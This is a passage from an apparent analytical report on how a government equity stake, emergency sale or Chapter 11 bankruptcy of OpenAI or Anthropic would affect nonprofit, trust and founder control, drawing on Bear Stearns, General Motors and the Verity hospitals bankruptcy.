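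No deal is known to have followed, and in the autumn Trump still said only that he "might" take stakes in the leading AI companies.

A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at its July valuation and would be worth $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The same stake in Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion at its offer price. If OpenAI issued new shares to the government for nothing, the Foundation's share of the cost would be 21% of $62.5 billion, or about $13 billion. Because OpenAI would receive no cash, the Foundation's directors would need a different justification than in a rescue. They could argue that public ownership spreads the benefits of AI, which is close to the Foundation's mission. Improving relations with the White House would be harder to defend as a use of charitable assets.

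Anthropic has already set aside a similar amount of stock for public purposes without changing who controls the company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received Class N stock equal to roughly 5% of all the company's shares. A transfer to the government could use the same class of non-voting stock, but other shareholders might reasonably object to giving away another 5%.

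Deutscher also mentions a "golden share", which carries vetoes over particular decisions and may have little financial value. U.S. Steel gave the government one to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and it lets the government veto certain plant closures. At OpenAI, a golden share with no vote on directors might avoid the Foundation's approval right over voting stock. A government veto over model releases could still clash with the Safety and Security Committee. It would let the government stop a release that the committee had allowed, but not force one that the committee wanted to halt.

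Congress might have to approve the 5% plan, according to Deutscher. It would almost certainly have to fund a large rescue. The Treasury's power to make new investments under the 2008 law expired in October 2010, and the Intel deal relied on funds that Congress had already approved for the chip industry.

A 5% stake would also change the government's interests in a later crisis. At today's valuations, the government would have more than $60 billion to lose if OpenAI failed. Critics of a bailout could fairly say that the stake gave officials another reason to approve one.

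### How much money would a rescue take?

The 2008 law authorised $700 billion for the whole financial system, or a little over $1 trillion in today's money. Congress later cut the limit to $475 billion. Anthropic's commitments for computing power alone were roughly $800 billion before it listed, according to Mowshowitz. The final prospectus gave its total commitments as about $900 billion.

Anthropic also has an unusual amount of cash. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. The listing added about $117 billion, bringing the total to roughly $248 billion. That is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from September 2026.

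Some of the new cash only replaced money that Anthropic could have drawn later. Zinner explains that when Google bought about $10 billion in shares, the further financing it had offered fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counts towards an earlier promise. Anthropic is safer having the money now, but it has $12.5 billion less to ask for in a future crisis.

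If Anthropic spent all its cash on its commitments, about $650 billion of them would remain. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, which also has to pay for staff and other costs. The company is counting on growth to cover the difference.

The government would not have to pay $650 billion at once. Suppose that in some future year Anthropic has used up its savings, owes suppliers $70 billion and can pay half of that from revenue, leaving a gap of $35 billion. That is more than the largest bank investments of October 2008, which were $25 billion each, but only 5% of the $700 billion Congress authorized that month. However, the same gap could appear the next year, when the commitments might be larger.

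A dollar of new capital in a bank could support ten dollars or more of loans, and the bank still had the dollar unless borrowers defaulted. An AI company in trouble would instead spend the government's dollar on chips and data-centre rent. A $100 billion investment might therefore fund Anthropic for less than three years at the $35 billion annual rate, with no guarantee that the company could then cover its own costs.

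OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments were more than $665 billion in July. Together, the two companies have promised to spend over $1.5 trillion, more than twice what Congress authorised for the 2008 bailout. Some of these contracts may cover the same data centres or allow cancellation, so the total owed could be smaller. But if the government paid in full, it would mostly be rescuing the suppliers. Officials would probably ask suppliers to accept less before putting in public money, and look for a stronger company to take on the rest.

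## What would happen if officials tried to arrange a sale?

A sale would pass most of the cost of a rescue to a private buyer, but very few companies could afford it. Anthropic was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion when its shares opened on their first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A buyer would pay far less in a crisis, but it would also take on hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for computing power.

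Officials arranged the sale of Bear Stearns between a Friday and a Sunday night. In the same time, they would probably get only a nonbinding outline of a deal for OpenAI, while Anthropic could sign a binding contract.

### A weekend at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI's lenders stop funding it on Friday 12 March 2027, before it has listed its shares. By Saturday the Treasury has found a large technology company willing to buy the whole business. If nobody waives a waiting period and nothing goes wrong, the sale closes 34 days after the funding stops.

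| Date in 2027 | Step | Could it go faster? |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 March | Both boards consider the offer, and OpenAI Group signs a non-binding outline | The boards share nine members and can meet on the same day |
| 15 March | The Foundation's notice reaches the attorneys general | They can waive some or all of the 21 days |
| 15 March | The companies file for federal merger review | This runs alongside the notice period |
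| 15 March onwards | Opponents can ask a court to stop the sale | This also runs in parallel, but officials cannot waive it |
| 5 April | The Foundation approves, OpenAI Group signs, and shareholders vote | All three can happen in a day |
| 14 April | The first merger waiting period ends | Federal agencies can end it early or extend it by months |
| 15 April | The sale closes | |

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group cannot sign until the Foundation has approved the sale, which it cannot do until the 21 days have passed. The buyer could therefore lower its offer or withdraw until 5 April. Bear's shareholders, by contrast, could hold out for a higher price because JPMorgan had already guaranteed Bear's trades.

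French companies face a similar problem because they often have to consult their employees before agreeing to a sale. The buyer therefore signs a binding promise to buy, while the seller remains free to refuse. OpenAI's buyer could do the same. Lawyers might argue about whether the promise was itself a definitive agreement, but OpenAI Group would not have agreed to sell anything.

The company would also need money to survive until closing. If it were losing $1 billion a week, it would need about $4.9 billion to cover 34 days. The buyer or the government could lend that on Sunday, since the memorandum does not list borrowing among the acts that need the Foundation's approval. A careful buyer would have any guarantee it gave OpenAI's suppliers end if the Foundation refused the sale.

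The shareholder vote should be one of the easier steps while OpenAI is private. Delaware law lets shareholders approve a merger by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could probably sign for a majority in an afternoon. After a stock-market listing, the company would probably have to hold a meeting, and Bear Stearns took ten and a half weeks to hold one.

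Merger review could take much longer than the charity's notice period. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal competition agencies and normally wait 30 days. If the agencies then ask for more documents, the review can last most of a year. A long review is quite possible for a sale to Google, for example, because it would combine two of the leading developers of AI models. Nine months at $1 billion a week would cost $39 billion.

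However, federal officials control the delay from competition review. In October 2008 the competition authorities cleared Wells Fargo's purchase of the bank Wachovia about a week after the companies announced it. Federal merger guidelines also make allowances for a failing company if it could not reorganise in bankruptcy and has looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Foreign regulators might still want their own review. The Treasury could ask the federal competition authorities to hurry, but it would have to persuade California and Delaware to waive their 21-day periods.

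### Why issuing more shares would not help

Bear Stearns helped its buyer win the shareholder vote by issuing it new shares equal to 39.5% of the enlarged total. If OpenAI Group did the same, the Foundation's ordinary stake would fall from 21% to 12.7%, and the buyer would need only another 10.5 percentage points for a majority. But the buyer would still need the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation's Class N stock gives it that right, and issuing other shares would not weaken it.

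OpenAI Group might also need the Foundation's permission to issue the shares. A buyer's lawyers could argue that the exception for Class B stock issued in acquisitions covers a purchase of OpenAI itself, but winning that argument would secure only the shareholder vote.

New shares would be even less useful at Anthropic. If the buyer received 39.5% of the Class A stock, it would have only 19.7% of the general vote, and the founders would still outvote everyone else.

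### The same weekend at Anthropic

No charity controls Anthropic, so its board could sign a binding merger agreement on Sunday 14 March. Delaware's merger statute then requires a majority of shareholder votes, which the founders can supply alone. If Anthropic's charter allows written approval, they could give it that same night.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Could it go faster? |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 March | The trust receives any notice it is owed, and the board votes | The trustees can reply at once |
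| 14 March | Anthropic and the buyer sign, and the founders approve in writing | Without written approval, shareholders must meet, probably months later |
| 15 March | The companies file for merger review | This runs alongside the shareholder paperwork |
| Late March | Anthropic sends other shareholders an information statement, at least 20 days before closing | This also runs alongside merger review |
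| Mid-April | The merger waiting period ends and the sale closes | Federal agencies can shorten or extend their review |

The two sales would therefore close at about the same time, but Anthropic's buyer would have a signed contract about three weeks earlier. That contract would reassure customers and suppliers when business opened on Monday.

The trust's four directors could stop the deal if they all held their seats and voted together, but the trust itself would have no vote on it, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The trust may still have its right to advance notice after the listing, but the notice would help the trustees only if it arrived before the founders signed, because replacing directors after that would probably be too late.

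A merger could cancel the trust's share. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock a vote on charter amendments that damage its rights, but courts have held that a merger with the same effect does not require the class's consent unless the charter says so. OpenAI's charter requires the Foundation's approval for harmful changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The trust's Class T stock has this protection only if Anthropic's charter has similar wording. Without it, directors the trust elected could join the founders in ending the trust's power.

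Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Those four could therefore veto a sale that every other shareholder supported, even though they would hold only about 5% of the company's economic value, at about 240 million ordinary shares each.

If one founder had left and the other six split evenly, the Class A vote would decide.

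| Holder | Can it block a sale alone? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, by refusing written approval |
| Microsoft, as an OpenAI shareholder | Probably not, unless a private contract gives it a veto |
| Either attorney general, at OpenAI | No; it can insist on notice, but needs a judge to stop the sale |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, but its four directors can if they agree |
| Anthropic's founders | Yes, if four of the seven vote against it |
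| Amazon or Google, as Anthropic shareholders | No, because their shares do not ordinarily vote on a merger |

### Elon Musk's offer for control of OpenAI

On 10 February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk tried to buy the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The group included Musk's laboratory xAI and several investment firms. OpenAI was not in financial trouble, but it was planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, so the nonprofit's directors would soon have to put a price on that control.

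The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Bret Taylor, its chair, said OpenAI was "not for sale" and accused Musk of trying to disrupt a competitor. The board's lawyer wrote in a letter that the offer was not really a bid, because Musk had told a court he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped its conversion. The lawyer added that even the original offer was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission.

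The directors' refusal ended Musk's $97.4 billion bid, because the nonprofit had no shareholders for him to appeal to. But the refusal is weak evidence about what would happen in a rescue, because OpenAI had other investors in 2025 and its directors could turn him down without risking the company's survival.

Musk's offer may have made it harder to undervalue the nonprofit. Press reports in late 2024 had suggested that the nonprofit would get about a quarter of the restructured company, a stake then valued at roughly $40 billion. Musk offered more than twice as much, which gave campaigners a figure to cite to the attorneys general.

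It is harder to show that the offer improved the final terms. The Foundation received 26%, barely more than the reports had suggested, plus its warrant. That stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025 mainly because investors valued the whole company at about $500 billion. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI reached that spring, 26% would have been worth $78 billion, less than Musk had offered. But his price also included control, which the Foundation kept.

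Musk had already sued OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien). No appeal is known to have changed that result.

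The verdict would not protect a future sale from lawsuits. Musk lost because he sued too late over earlier events, but a sale in 2027 would be a new event with a new deadline. He or another donor would still have to show a right to sue on the charity's behalf.

### What the buyer would get

If the buyer acquired all of OpenAI Group's shares, including Class N, the company would keep its charter, contracts and debts. Not For Private Gain notes that the charter makes the charitable mission the company's stated public benefit. The new directors would at first have to put that mission ahead of profit on safety and security issues.

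This protection might not last long. Once the Foundation sold its Class N stock, the new owner could vote to change the mission without the Foundation's consent. The attorneys general would therefore have to negotiate any lasting promises before the sale, with the buyer as a party to them.

The Foundation's contract with OpenAI Group over the Safety and Security Committee would normally survive a change of owner, so a committee of an outside charity could still halt releases by the buyer's new subsidiary. The buyer would probably ask the Foundation to end the contract or limit it to existing models. Otherwise, if the buyer combined OpenAI's technology with its own, it and the Foundation would have to decide which of the resulting models the committee could stop.

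A buyer could avoid both problems by purchasing the models and other assets instead of the shares. The charter and the committee's contract would stay with the old company, along with any debts the buyer did not agree to take on. But this would plainly be a sale of material assets, so it would still need the Foundation's written approval.

Microsoft's rights would be harder to leave behind. Under the October 2025 agreement described by Fortune, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach artificial general intelligence. It can also use the confidential methods behind them until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A buyer such as Google or Amazon would be paying for technology that Microsoft, a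 direct competitor, could also use. It might also have to rent $250 billion of computing from Microsoft instead of using its own data centres.

Microsoft would not have this problem, so it might be willing to pay more than anyone else. It could also wait, since it would keep its access to the technology even if another bidder won.

The buyer could not force the staff to stay. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The buyer would need to offer employees new stock, because an insolvency would probably have wiped out their old stock. Rijo reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor also lose their Class E voting stock. That stock has no economic value, so losing it is unlikely to deter anyone who has a better job offer.

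### Hiring the team instead

A company can hire a laboratory's researchers and license its technology without buying the business. In March 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, a start-up with about 70 employees. It hired two of the founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection used the money to repay its investors and continued as a smaller business.

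Windsurf, which makes AI tools for programmers, found a buyer over a weekend in July 2025, much as Bear Stearns did in 2008. OpenAI had planned to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology might have covered Windsurf's too. On Friday 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license its technology. By Monday Cognition, another start-up, had agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including most of its staff.

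These deals are fast because the old company keeps its shares and legal identity, so they usually do not need a merger vote. They can still face merger review. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it because it saw little harm to competition.

At OpenAI, much would depend on whether the licence counted as a "sale of material assets", a phrase the memorandum does not define. A non-exclusive licence is not literally a sale, because OpenAI would still own the technology and could license it to others. Employees cannot be sold either, because a company does not own them. An exclusive licence might need the Foundation's written approval, because OpenAI Group needs that approval for a deemed liquidation event, and many venture-capital charters define such events to include an exclusive licence of nearly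 all of a company's assets.

The Foundation could reasonably argue that the whole package needs its approval. If OpenAI licensed its best models to a buyer and promised not to object as its researchers left, little of value would remain, and a judge might treat the deal as a sale. But the definition's wording is uncertain enough that a buyer in a hurry might try such a deal. The Foundation would do better to replace OpenAI Group's board before the company signed than to argue about the definition afterwards.

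The Safety and Security Committee might also have a say in a sale. Transferring a model to another company looks like a security issue, because the buyer could use it without OpenAI's safeguards. The committee could reasonably treat the transfer as a release and demand conditions.

None of this would stop Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff. It already has a licence to OpenAI's models, so it could keep using them without a new agreement. At Anthropic, a buyer would need a new licence, which might require notice to the trust. Anthropic's founders would have a conflict of interest if the buyer was also offering them jobs.

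Hiring the team would be a poor substitute for a rescue if officials wanted to protect the company's lenders. Suppose a laboratory owes $40 billion. One buyer offers $60 billion for the whole business, which would repay the lenders in full and leave $20 billion for shareholders, including $4.2 billion for a charity with a 21% stake. Another buyer offers $25 billion for a licence and hires the researchers. If the rest of the company is then worthless, the lenders lose $15 billion and the charity gets nothing.

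OpenAI is also much larger than Inflection or Windsurf. It has thousands of employees, a huge number of users and contracts for data centres that someone would have to keep running. Hire-and-license deals have grown larger, and Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion for one with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. A deal of that size might save OpenAI's research, but it would do little for suppliers expecting hundreds of billions of dollars.

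### Could OpenAI hand itself to a safer competitor?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter is a statement of principles, separate from the company's legal charter. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

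The idea was to avoid a race in which two developers neglected safety to finish first. It could also give the directors of a failing OpenAI a reason to choose one buyer over another. If the Foundation believed that Anthropic was careful and close to the goal, it could argue that helping Anthropic would serve the mission better than selling to the highest bidder. The board approached Anthropic about a merger in 2023, which shows that directors may take such an idea seriously, even though the talks failed.

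It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain listed it among the safeguards whose future under the proposed restructuring was unknown. The California Attorney General's final memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. That is a stronger commitment than just keeping the Charter on a website, but the memorandum does not specify a consequence if the company ignores one of the principles.

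Running out of cash would also not trigger OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a competitor unless a suitable project was close to its goal. Even then, "assisting" might mean lending researchers or sharing safety work, without a sale. The directors would have to decide which competitor deserved their help, and they could easily disagree with a government that preferred a richer or more cooperative buyer.

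A voluntary handover would need the same consents as any other sale, and merger review might be harder to pass. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to stop competing, however good their reasons. The safer competitor would also have to want the company. Anthropic might gladly accept OpenAI's researchers and models but refuse its chip and data-centre contracts, which total more than $665 billion, because Anthropic already has about $900 billion of commitments.

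## What does bankruptcy do to nonprofit and trust control?

Outside bankruptcy, officials who want to inject equity or arrange a sale need the agreement of the people who control OpenAI or Anthropic. In bankruptcy, a judge can approve a deal over the objections of shareholders, including those with special control shares. Large companies usually file under Chapter 11 of the federal Bankruptcy Code, which stops creditors from collecting while the company keeps operating and proposes a plan for paying them.

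### Which organisations could creditors force into bankruptcy?

Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy, but the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 303* exempts any corporation that is not a "moneyed, business, or commercial corporation". A Senate report printed with the statute lists charitable organisations and foundations among those exempt.

The Code doesn't define that phrase. According to Pillsbury's *Creditors Face Limits on Involuntary Bankruptcy Petitions*, some courts look only at an organisation's founding documents, but the modern trend is to consider its activities too. In *In re MAEDC Mesa Ridge* (2005), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed a petition by unpaid contractors against a charity that ran an apartment complex much like a commercial landlord. The OpenAI Foundation mostly makes grants and holds shares, so it should qualify for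 the exemption at least as easily, although a creditor would point out that those shares give it control of a huge business.

The exemption protects less than it seems to because OpenAI Group, which runs the business, has the large debts, not the Foundation. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both business corporations, and their public-benefit status does not exempt them. Three creditors with undisputed, unsecured claims totalling a little over $20,000 can file a bankruptcy petition against either company. If the company fights the petition, the creditors have to show that it is generally not paying its debts on time. If they lose, they may owe its legal costs, and damages too if they filed in bad faith.

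| Organisation | Can creditors force it into bankruptcy? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | No |
| OpenAI Group | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No; only a business trust can go bankrupt, and this one almost certainly isn't |

The law protects the charity that owns OpenAI's control shares but not the company itself, so saying only that a nonprofit controls OpenAI is misleading.

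### Do the rules for charities protect OpenAI's models?

Congress added three rules in 2005 to stop charities from using bankruptcy to escape state charity law. One, in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 363*, allows a bankrupt nonprofit to sell property only as state law permits. Another, in *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 541* (2011), lets a bankrupt tax-exempt charity transfer property to a non-charity only under the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy.

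If the Foundation filed for bankruptcy, both rules would apply to any sale of its Class N stock, and California and Delaware could insist on their 21 days' notice. If OpenAI Group filed, neither rule would apply, because the bankrupt company would be a business. The Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group do not make it the owner of the company's models and contracts.

The third rule, paragraph (a)(16) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 1129*, is worded more loosely. It requires "all transfers of property under the plan" to follow any applicable state law on transfers by nonprofits. An attorney general could argue that taking away the Foundation's Class N stock under a plan is a transfer of a charity's property. Creditors would answer that the plan cancels the old stock and issues new stock, so the Foundation transfers nothing. The creditors probably have the better argument, but no court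 is known to have ruled on a control share like this one.

An attorney general might also claim that OpenAI Group holds some of its technology in trust for charity, since a charity developed it. When a bankrupt company holds property in trust for another party, its creditors can't take that party's interest. But this claim looks unlikely to succeed, because the Foundation accepted shares in place of its old rights in the 2025 recapitalization, with both attorneys general watching, and most of the valuable technology is recent.

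### What the Foundation and the trust would keep

Suppose an AI company in Chapter 11 owes $300 billion, none of it secured, and its business is worth $200 billion.

The $300 billion could be much less than the company had promised to pay. A bankrupt company can "reject" a contract, which means it stops performing and the other side gets a claim for damages. The Code caps those damages for leases of buildings. If 15 years remain on a data-centre lease at $4 billion a year, the landlord was expecting $60 billion but can claim only about $9 billion for the lost rent. The cap might not cover contracts for computing services, which are a large part of what AI companies buy.

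Under section 1129, if a class of unsecured creditors votes against the plan, the plan must either pay that class in full or give nothing to anyone who ranks below it. With $200 billion to divide among claims of $300 billion, creditors recover 67 cents on the dollar, probably in new shares, and shareholders get nothing.

| Holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | Claims of $300 billion | All the new shares, worth $200 billion |
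| OpenAI Foundation | 21% of the ordinary shares, a warrant and Class N | Whatever it owns outside OpenAI |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Nothing to vote |
| Anthropic's founders | Class F and ordinary shares | Nothing |

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 1141*, the plan ends the rights of the shareholders it covers once the judge confirms it, and it binds them whether or not they accepted it. The law counts shareholders who receive nothing as having rejected the plan, so they don't get a meaningful vote.

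The Class T share is especially easy to cancel because it carries no economic rights. The Bankruptcy Code guarantees each objecting shareholder at least what a liquidation would have paid, and the trustees who hold this share would have received nothing.

The charter's protection for the Class T share, which loops described before the listing, would not help much either, because a Chapter 11 plan can cancel shares and rewrite the charter. Delaware law then lets the company carry out the court's order without a vote by its directors or shareholders. The new owners could also drop the company's public-benefit status.

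OpenAI Group could separately ask the court to reject its contract with the Foundation over the Safety and Security Committee and its contract to provide the Foundation with free staff and technology. The Foundation would be left with a damages claim, and the lost right to halt a model release is hard to value in dollars.

The result depends heavily on the valuation. If the judge valued the business at $350 billion, creditors would be paid in full and shareholders would have $50 billion left. The Foundation's 21% would be worth $10.5 billion, and it would have a strong case for keeping Class N. Its lawyers would therefore hire experts to argue for a valuation above $300 billion. That argument might succeed, because an AI company's value depends mostly on guesses about future revenue.

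### Selling the business to a new company

Confirming a plan can take many months. A section 363 sale is faster because the company sells its business first and divides the money later. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. On 10 July it sold its best assets to a new company majority-owned by the US Treasury, and the old shareholders got nothing.

Officials could do the same with OpenAI. The new company would own the models, and its charter would have no Class N stock. The Foundation would still have the sole right to appoint the old company's board, but the old company would no longer have a business. The merger waiting period would be 15 days instead of the usual 30, unless the agencies extended it. If OpenAI's privacy policy promised users not to pass on their personal data, the judge might have to appoint an ombudsman before approving a sale of chat records.

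The Foundation would object that the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group sells material assets. Creditors would answer that this approval is just another shareholder right, and bankruptcy judges routinely approve sales without a shareholder vote. The approval requirement is unusual enough that a judge would have to decide the point.

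The Foundation could also try to replace the directors who proposed the sale. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled in the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, that shareholders can normally keep electing directors during Chapter 11. The court added that they would probably lose that right if the company were insolvent, because they would no longer have a real stake in it. If the board refused every reasonable offer, creditors could ask the judge to appoint a trustee to run the company.

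### Could they bargain to keep control?

According to the notes printed with section 1129, a class of creditors that accepts the plan can give up value to those ranked below it, provided any dissenting class in between is paid in full. A class accepts if the creditors voting for the plan hold at least two-thirds of the voted debt and make up more than half of those voting. If all $300 billion were in one class and everyone voted, creditors owed just over $100 billion could block a deal that left the Foundation in control.

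Creditors might still agree, because a long bankruptcy could ruin the company they were about to own. The Foundation can block an out-of-court sale. If the business were worth $200 billion after an out-of-court settlement but only $150 billion after six months of litigation and resignations, the Foundation's cooperation could save creditors up to $50 billion. In exchange, the Foundation might ask for a 5% stake worth $10 billion, or for the safety committee to keep its powers.

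The nonprofit would have a harder time keeping the right to choose the whole board. Section 1123 of the Bankruptcy Code requires a reorganised company's charter to distribute votes among its share classes in an "appropriate" way. A creditor could reasonably ask why a charity with no money left in the company should appoint every director. The charter must also prohibit new non-voting shares and give preferred shareholders a way to elect directors if their dividends go unpaid. A government that invested through a Chapter 11 plan might therefore have to take votes it didn't want.

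The Foundation could try to buy back control, but it has little cash, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that former owners can't have an exclusive right to buy the new shares.

Anthropic's trust has even less to offer, since it has no formal veto over a sale. Its best hope would be the staff, because new owners would need the researchers to stay. If enough researchers insisted on keeping the trust, creditors might decide that agreeing would cost them less than refusing.

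### What the attorneys general could do in court

The 2005 law lets an attorney general speak in disputes about transfers by a bankrupt nonprofit. If OpenAI Group itself went bankrupt, the attorney general would have to qualify as a "party in interest", meaning someone whom the case directly affects. California should qualify easily because it is already suing OpenAI Group for penalties, which makes it a potential creditor. It could then object to the plan but not veto it.

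A bankruptcy filing triggers an "automatic stay", which halts most lawsuits against the company. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers, though they can't use it to collect money. So California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could probably continue, and the state could enforce an injunction against unsafe testing. The state would have to wait with the other creditors to collect any fines.

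Courts ask whether a government is protecting public safety or somebody's financial interest. A lawsuit to stop a dangerous release should pass that test, but one aimed at preserving the value of the Foundation's shares probably wouldn't. The stay also does not normally cover the Foundation, so an attorney general could still sue its directors for mishandling the crisis.

### The Verity hospitals

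California's attorney general tested the limits of this power in the bankruptcy of Verity Health System, a nonprofit hospital chain that filed in August 2018. In 2015 the attorney general's office had approved a restructuring of the chain and imposed more than 20 conditions on each of two hospitals in Santa Clara County. The conditions, which included maintaining emergency and intensive care, were meant to bind future owners.

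The county offered $235 million for the two hospitals on the understanding that it could withdraw if the conditions remained. Verity's bankers had contacted over 170 potential buyers, and nobody else bid. Xavier Becerra, then the attorney general, objected at first, but five days before the hearing his office filed a response stating that he "does not object to the sale". At the hearing, his lawyers called this "inartfully drafted".

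Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California held in his *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018) that Becerra had given up his right to object, and he allowed the sale free of the conditions. Becerra appealed and asked for a pause, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale* reports that the sale closed on 1 March 2019. Under section 363, a sale to a good-faith buyer stands even if an appeal later succeeds, unless a court has paused the sale.

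Verity's other sales were less one-sided. The court approved a $610 million sale of four more hospitals in April 2019, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Bloomberg Law's *California Clears Way for Sale of Verity Hospitals, With Strings* (2019) reported that Becerra consented in September on condition that the hospitals stay open for at least five years and provide set amounts of charity care. The deal collapsed. One of the four hospitals, St. Vincent in Los Angeles, closed in January 2020, and by February Verity was suing the buyer.

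Verity then sold the remaining hospitals separately. It agreed to sell St. Francis Medical Center to Prime Healthcare for more than $350 million, and challenged three of Becerra's 21 conditions as too burdensome. Robles approved the sale over Becerra's objections, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Verity Gets Green Light to Sell Los Angeles Hospital Out of Bankruptcy*. The three sides later settled, and their agreed order, signed by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, declared the court's ruling on the conditions "vacated and withdrawn". For that sale only, the order treated the disputed conditions as an "interest in property", the kind of right a bankruptcy sale can remove. The conditions on the two Seton hospitals survived, and the attorney general later sued the new owner to enforce them.

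Verity is a weak precedent because Becerra lost the first dispute largely over a badly worded filing, and the settlement erased the later ruling. Still, he could not stop the first sale even though he was in a stronger position than any attorney general would be with OpenAI Group. Verity was itself a nonprofit, so the charity rules applied to its property, and California law required his written consent to sell its hospitals.

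### Is insolvency where mission control is weakest?

The OpenAI Foundation can refuse a buyer indefinitely while OpenAI Group is solvent, and Anthropic's founders can vote down any merger. If either company owes more than it is worth, a bankruptcy judge can cancel the shares that carry these powers.

One reply is that managers would choose when and where to file. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, who could file while the company was still worth more than its debts. They could choose a court in Delaware or California, or in another state where a subsidiary had already filed. For the first 120 days, only the company can propose a plan, and the judge can extend that period to 18 months. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors could decide when to file if all four seats were filled.

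A company that has run out of cash can't use much of this advantage. It would need a new loan to operate during bankruptcy, and the lender would set deadlines and perhaps insist on a quick sale, as the Treasury did at General Motors. Creditors could also file a bankruptcy petition against the company before it files its own. Boards rarely file early, because directors who still see a chance of new investment don't want to frighten customers and staff.

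The people in control would have the most bargaining power in the last few weeks before a bankruptcy filing, when creditors still needed their signatures for a deal that cost less than bankruptcy. If the Foundation waited for the judge to value the company, it would risk losing control if the valuation were not above $300 billion.

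## Could the federal government override these structures or go round them?

A bankruptcy judge can cancel control shares only after a company has filed for bankruptcy. Before then, the federal government has other ways to override or bypass the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their powers rest on Delaware company law, private contracts and, at OpenAI, two agreements with state officials. Congress can override all of these. Officials who couldn't wait for Congress could put pressure on the directors or offer help that doesn't require anyone's vote.

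The people who designed these structures worried mainly about investors, who can offer or withhold money. A government can also take a company's products off the market and change the law.

### How nine banks agreed in an afternoon

On 13 October 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them to sell preferred stock to the government. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, later obtained his talking points under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents seem to show that the banks had no choice, according to CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009).

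According to Reason's *Paulson/Bernanke to Banks*, Paulson planned to tell the banks that it was not "tenable to opt out", because a bank that did so would be "vulnerable and exposed". He planned to warn any bank that still didn't want the capital that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". Richard Kovacevich of Wells Fargo objected that his bank didn't need the money, but he signed that day, as did the other eight banks. The sales still needed approval from the banks' boards, which gave it within days.

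The meeting is good evidence that officials can get formal consent quickly, even from companies that don't want to give it. But the threat worked because bank regulators can order a bank to raise capital. No federal agency is known to have that power over an AI company.

Officials could more easily copy the other half of the offer, a promise to guarantee the banks' new debt. The government insisted that each bank both accept the guarantee and issue shares to the government. A failing AI company would badly want a guarantee, so officials could refuse to give one unless the company also issued shares.

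### Would charity directors and trustees sign too?

Anthropic faced a similar deadline in February 2026 and refused to comply. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

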